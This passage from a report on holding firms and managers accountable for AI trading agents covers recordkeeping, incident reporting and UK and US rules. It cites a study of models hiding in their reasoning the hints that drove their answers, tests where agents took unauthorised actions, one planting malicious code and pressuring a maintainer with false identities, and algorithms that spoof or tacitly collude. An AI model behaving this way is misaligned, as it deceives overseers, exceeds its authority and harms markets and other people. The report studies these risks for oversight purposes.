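| Everything the model read, including its instructions, the news and its stored memory | Whether the headline was there, and whether an attacker had planted instructions |
| Each tool call (a request to other software, such as a price database), with its time and the reply | Which facts the agent checked before it sent the order |
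| The limits in force at 10:04, and who had last changed them | Whether a control failed or somebody had loosened it |
| What the person approving or monitoring the agent saw and did | Whether that person had a real chance to object |

Storage limits don't justify discarding the text a trading agent reads. If the agent reads 50,000 words for each decision and decides once a minute through London's trading day, the text takes up about 40 gigabytes a year, which would fit on a phone. However, a firm may not be free to keep confidential client data and licensed news for years or hand them over.

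With such records, staff can test an explanation, such as that a headline led an agent to sell. They run the decision 100 times with the headline and 100 times without it, because a language model's answers vary from one run to the next. If the agent sells 97 times with the headline and four times without it, the headline is very probably the reason. Staff need the same version of the model to run this test, and suppliers retire old versions.

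Asking the model for its reasons is easier, but its explanation is poor evidence. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) slipped hints about the answers into test questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its written reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Newer models may disclose more, but a trading agent could similarly sell because of a headline and write that the share looked expensive. Investigators should read the agent's reasoning for leads, then check them against the tool calls and the repeated runs.

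### What firms should be able to show beforehand

An investigator can't recover records that a firm never kept, so supervisors need to ask about recordkeeping before anything fails. IOSCO's toolkit of May 2026 gives them a list of areas to examine, tools for doing so, and indicators of how widely firms use AI. The tools cover governance, outside suppliers, disclosure, and recordkeeping and reporting, and they include sample questions for meetings and inspections, according to a summary by Regulation Tomorrow (2026). IOSCO published the toolkit separately from the full report so that inspectors could carry it on visits.

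A good inspector would probably go beyond the sample questions and ask a firm to reconstruct an ordinary trade its agent made the previous week, because a firm that needs three weeks to reconstruct a harmless trade won't do it faster after a crash.

IOSCO's AI supervisory toolkit is not binding. According to Mondo Visione's *IOSCO Publishes AI Supervisory Toolkit* (2026), IOSCO's next step was to review firms' current governance, disclosure and recordkeeping practices, using a survey that closed in June. That IOSCO published the toolkit before this review suggests that the industry has not yet agreed on which AI records to keep.

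In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) proposed 12 "sound practices" for financial institutions that adopt AI. Four concern the whole organisation, including the role of the board and senior management in deciding whether to adopt AI and on what scale, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026). Others cover an AI system from risk assessment and the choice of model to its daily performance. The practices also include explainability and human oversight, according to Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026).

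In its consultation, the FSB asked whether the practices were flexible enough for newer types of AI and invited more case studies, particularly from firms that aren't banks. The lack of such case studies is a significant gap for fast markets, where specialist trading firms do much of the trading. The FSB published the final version, which includes advice on triggers for human approval, in October.

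Like the toolkit, the practices are voluntary. They could still have some legal effect, because a manager who ignored them would find it harder to argue later that she had acted reasonably.

### Reporting failures and near misses

British regulators published rules in March 2026 on when financial firms must report operational incidents. The rules take effect on 18 March 2027, according to the FCA's *PS26/2* (2026). An incident is an event, or a series of linked events, that disrupts a firm's operations and either interrupts a service to an outside user or compromises that user's data. Linklaters' *UK firms given one year to prepare* explains that firms must report only incidents that have happened and that cross a threshold. The FCA's threshold concerns harm to consumers, the firm's soundness or the stability of markets. Firms don't have to report near misses but may still tell their supervisor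 about them, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

The fake-headline sale probably wouldn't qualify. The fund lost money, but no customer lost a service and no data leaked. Citigroup's mistaken basket would also be doubtful, since its systems kept running. Firms must also tell the FCA anything it would reasonably expect to know and report suspected market abuse, but these duties leave more to the firm's judgement.

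On 19 October the FCA appeared to change its position. Jessica Rusu, its chief data, information and intelligence officer, said in a speech that rules on reporting major incidents would extend to significant AI failures and near misses, according to Legal 500. She called near-miss reporting for AI agents a regulatory priority. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports her as saying that reporting "must" extend, which sounds more like an aim than a decision. Neither account gives a date for the extension or defines a near miss, and the March rules remain unchanged.

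Defining which events firms must report will be difficult. Pre-trade controls routinely stop bad orders, and a firm whose gateway rejects 1,000 orders a day would file about 250,000 reports a year if each one counted. The FCA could ask for reports only when the last remaining control stopped an order or an agent tried to exceed its authority. Even rare reports could be valuable. If a supplier's update causes one odd trade at each of 40 firms, a regulator with all 40 reports could see a pattern that each firm alone would miss.

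The United States has begun with a narrower category, "control incidents", in which a highly capable agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its limits. On 16 October, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and two security agencies published voluntary practices on these incidents. The practices apply mainly to training and testing, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

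The op-ed describes tests in July by Britain's AI Security Institute, in which agents took unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer, who refused. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the result does not measure how often products on sale fail. The op-ed proposes recording an agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, how people contained it and what followed. For example, a record might state that a trading agent was assigned to sell up to 1,000 shares and tried to sell 40,000.

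People also have to be willing to report. American pilots send accounts of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before anyone else sees them. The aviation regulator generally won't fine a pilot for an unintentional violation if she reports it within ten days. The FCA would both receive the reports and decide whom to fine, so a firm's lawyers may advise it to describe as little as possible. Firms would probably report more candidly to a separate body, or if the FCA promised not to use the reports for penalties, but either change might protect firms that deserve a fine.

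Reports from single firms can also miss an event that no single firm caused. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticises the European Commission's draft guidelines on reporting serious incidents under the AI Act for assuming that one system causes each incident. It cites the flash crash and German fuel prices as cases in which systems reacted to each other, and argues that the guidelines should recognise such interactions as a cause. That change would improve the reports, but each firm would still see only its own side of an interaction. In markets, an authority needs every firm's order records to see the rest.

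### A name for every responsibility

Knight and Citigroup paid their penalties as firms, and their shareholders bore the cost. Britain also tries to hold individuals responsible through the Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in 2016 and reached most other financial firms in 2019. Regulators must approve each senior manager, and the firm must set out in writing what she is responsible for. The FCA or PRA can penalise her if the firm broke a rule in an activity she was responsible for and she didn't take the steps a person in her position could reasonably be expected to take to avoid it.

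The regulator has to prove all of this. A 2013 law would have made senior managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but Parliament dropped that requirement before it took effect.

Two cases illustrate the reasonable-steps test. In 2018 TSB, a British bank, moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system built by a sister company, and many customers lost access to their accounts. In 2023 the PRA fined the bank's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not done enough to check the supplier's assurances that it was ready. Under an older regime with a similar test, the FCA's predecessor tried to fine John Pottage, who had run a wealth management business at the Swiss bank UBS, £100,000 for being too slow to order a full review of its controls. A tribunal found in 2012 that his response had been reasonable, and he was not fined.

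Abarca's case may matter more for AI. According to Legal 500, 81% of firms in the Bank of England and FCA's October survey relied on vendor assurance and contracts for their most important outside AI systems. A manager who accepts a supplier's word that a model is safe without checking it is in much the same position as Abarca was.

### Reasonable steps at machine speed

Suppose an agent loses £10 million in 20 seconds, too fast for anyone to stop it. The test still works because it also covers the months before the loss. A regulator can ask whether the head of trading knew that the agent was running, whether it had a loss limit outside the model, who had raised the limit, and what she did about odd trades the previous week. The answers are in dated documents, if the firm kept them. At Knight, regulators could have asked why the $2 million account limit blocked nothing.

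The examples of good and poor practice that the FCA published alongside Rusu's speech give some idea of what it expects. Senior managers needn't understand every technical detail of a model but must understand enough to challenge its use, according to Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026). The FCA also warned firms not to rely too heavily on a human in the loop. If a person often has to step in to prevent a bad outcome, the firm should consider changing the model or how it is used. National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* (2026) adds that some firms had deployed AI before deciding who governed it, so staff had no clear way to raise risks that emerged.

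The test works less well for a failure that nobody foresaw. If the head of trading tested the agent as other firms do, set sensible limits and followed up every alert, she probably acted reasonably, however large the loss. The firm is still accountable for any rule it broke, but no individual is. Sparing her seems fair, but it means that other firms' practice sets much of the standard, and only about half of the British firms surveyed monitor their AI systems continuously.

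The test also doesn't apply when the firm has broken no rule. Two algorithms that learn, without communicating, to compete less hard can take money from other investors every day. This conduct remains largely outside competition law, so a regulator could hardly penalise the head of trading for failing to prevent it.

Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England argued in a May 2024 speech that heads of trading remain responsible for what their algorithms do. He took a similar line in November 2026. According to Legal 500, he described a "new age of delegation" but said that delegation was not new, and nor was the risk that an agent's aims differ from its principal's. He asked for good governance, transparency and compliance with existing rules, and did not call for new rules.

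Bank managers have long answered for human traders who hid losses or broke limits, and they can fairly be held responsible for trading algorithms in the same way. But evidence of intent is harder to find when an algorithm misbehaves. Colleagues can describe a human trader's behaviour, investigators can question him under threat of prosecution, and his messages often show what he meant to do. In 2015 Michael Coscia became the first person convicted under America's 2010 law against spoofing, partly because the programmer who wrote his software testified that Coscia had asked for orders that would act as decoys. If an algorithm learned to spoof after somebody told it only to maximise profit, investigators would find no such request.

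In the United States, spoofing means placing an order with the intent to cancel it, so it matters a great deal there whether software can intend anything. British and EU market abuse rules also cover orders that are likely to give a false signal, whatever the trader intended, so a regulator there could act against the firm without settling that question. Consistent with this, four British regulators, including the FCA, said in October that the autonomy of software agents acting for members of the public doesn't reduce the responsibility of the organisation that deploys them.

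### Rules that leave AI out

Since 2011, American banking supervisors had expected banks to have their models checked by competent people who hadn't built them and had the authority to object. But their 2026 guidance on model risk excludes generative and agentic AI. Banks must still run their business safely, though examiners have no agreed standard for judging the models that are hardest to check.

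There is a reasonable case for the exclusion. Firms at the Bank of England's roundtables said that traditional validation couldn't cope with such systems, and a rule that nobody can follow properly mostly produces paperwork. But the exclusion means that a bank running the same agent in London and New York has different duties in each. The PRA's 2023 statement on model risk is broad enough to cover AI. According to the Bank of England's summary, several roundtable participants called the statement pragmatic, and most didn't yet see a need for detailed rules on AI, which they would have to follow themselves.

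In January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs that scrutinises the finance ministry and the financial regulators, said that the wait-and-see approach of the Bank of England and the FCA was exposing the public to "potential serious harm". Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* reports that the committee's chair, Meg Hillier, did not believe the financial sector was ready for a major AI incident.

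The regulators' reply was partly a denial and partly a concession. The Bank rejected the description in April and pointed to its simulations. The FCA promised in March to publish examples of good and poor practice, and it published 20 short case studies in October, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026). Breeden's June speech suggested that rules specific to AI might follow, according to CNA's *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*.

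The committee's criticism now looks too harsh about how active the regulators have been, but it still applies to accountability. The FCA's examples create no new requirements, so a head of trading deciding how much testing of an agent is reasonable has illustrations but no standard. A precise standard would also have drawbacks, because firms would do only as much testing as it required and it would soon be out of date. The FCA intends to update the examples as the technology changes.

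Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told the committee on 13 October that he wasn't asking for new powers over AI. But he said Parliament might eventually have to reconsider which tools the FCA covers, because AI that gives general information instead of a personal recommendation falls outside regulation. Four in five less experienced investors aged 18 to 40 have used AI to help them invest, according to The Paypers, but only 40% of consumers realise that they have no recourse if they act on such a tool's advice. The FCA has asked the companies behind these tools for clear disclaimers. Its *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in late November, addresses technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms.
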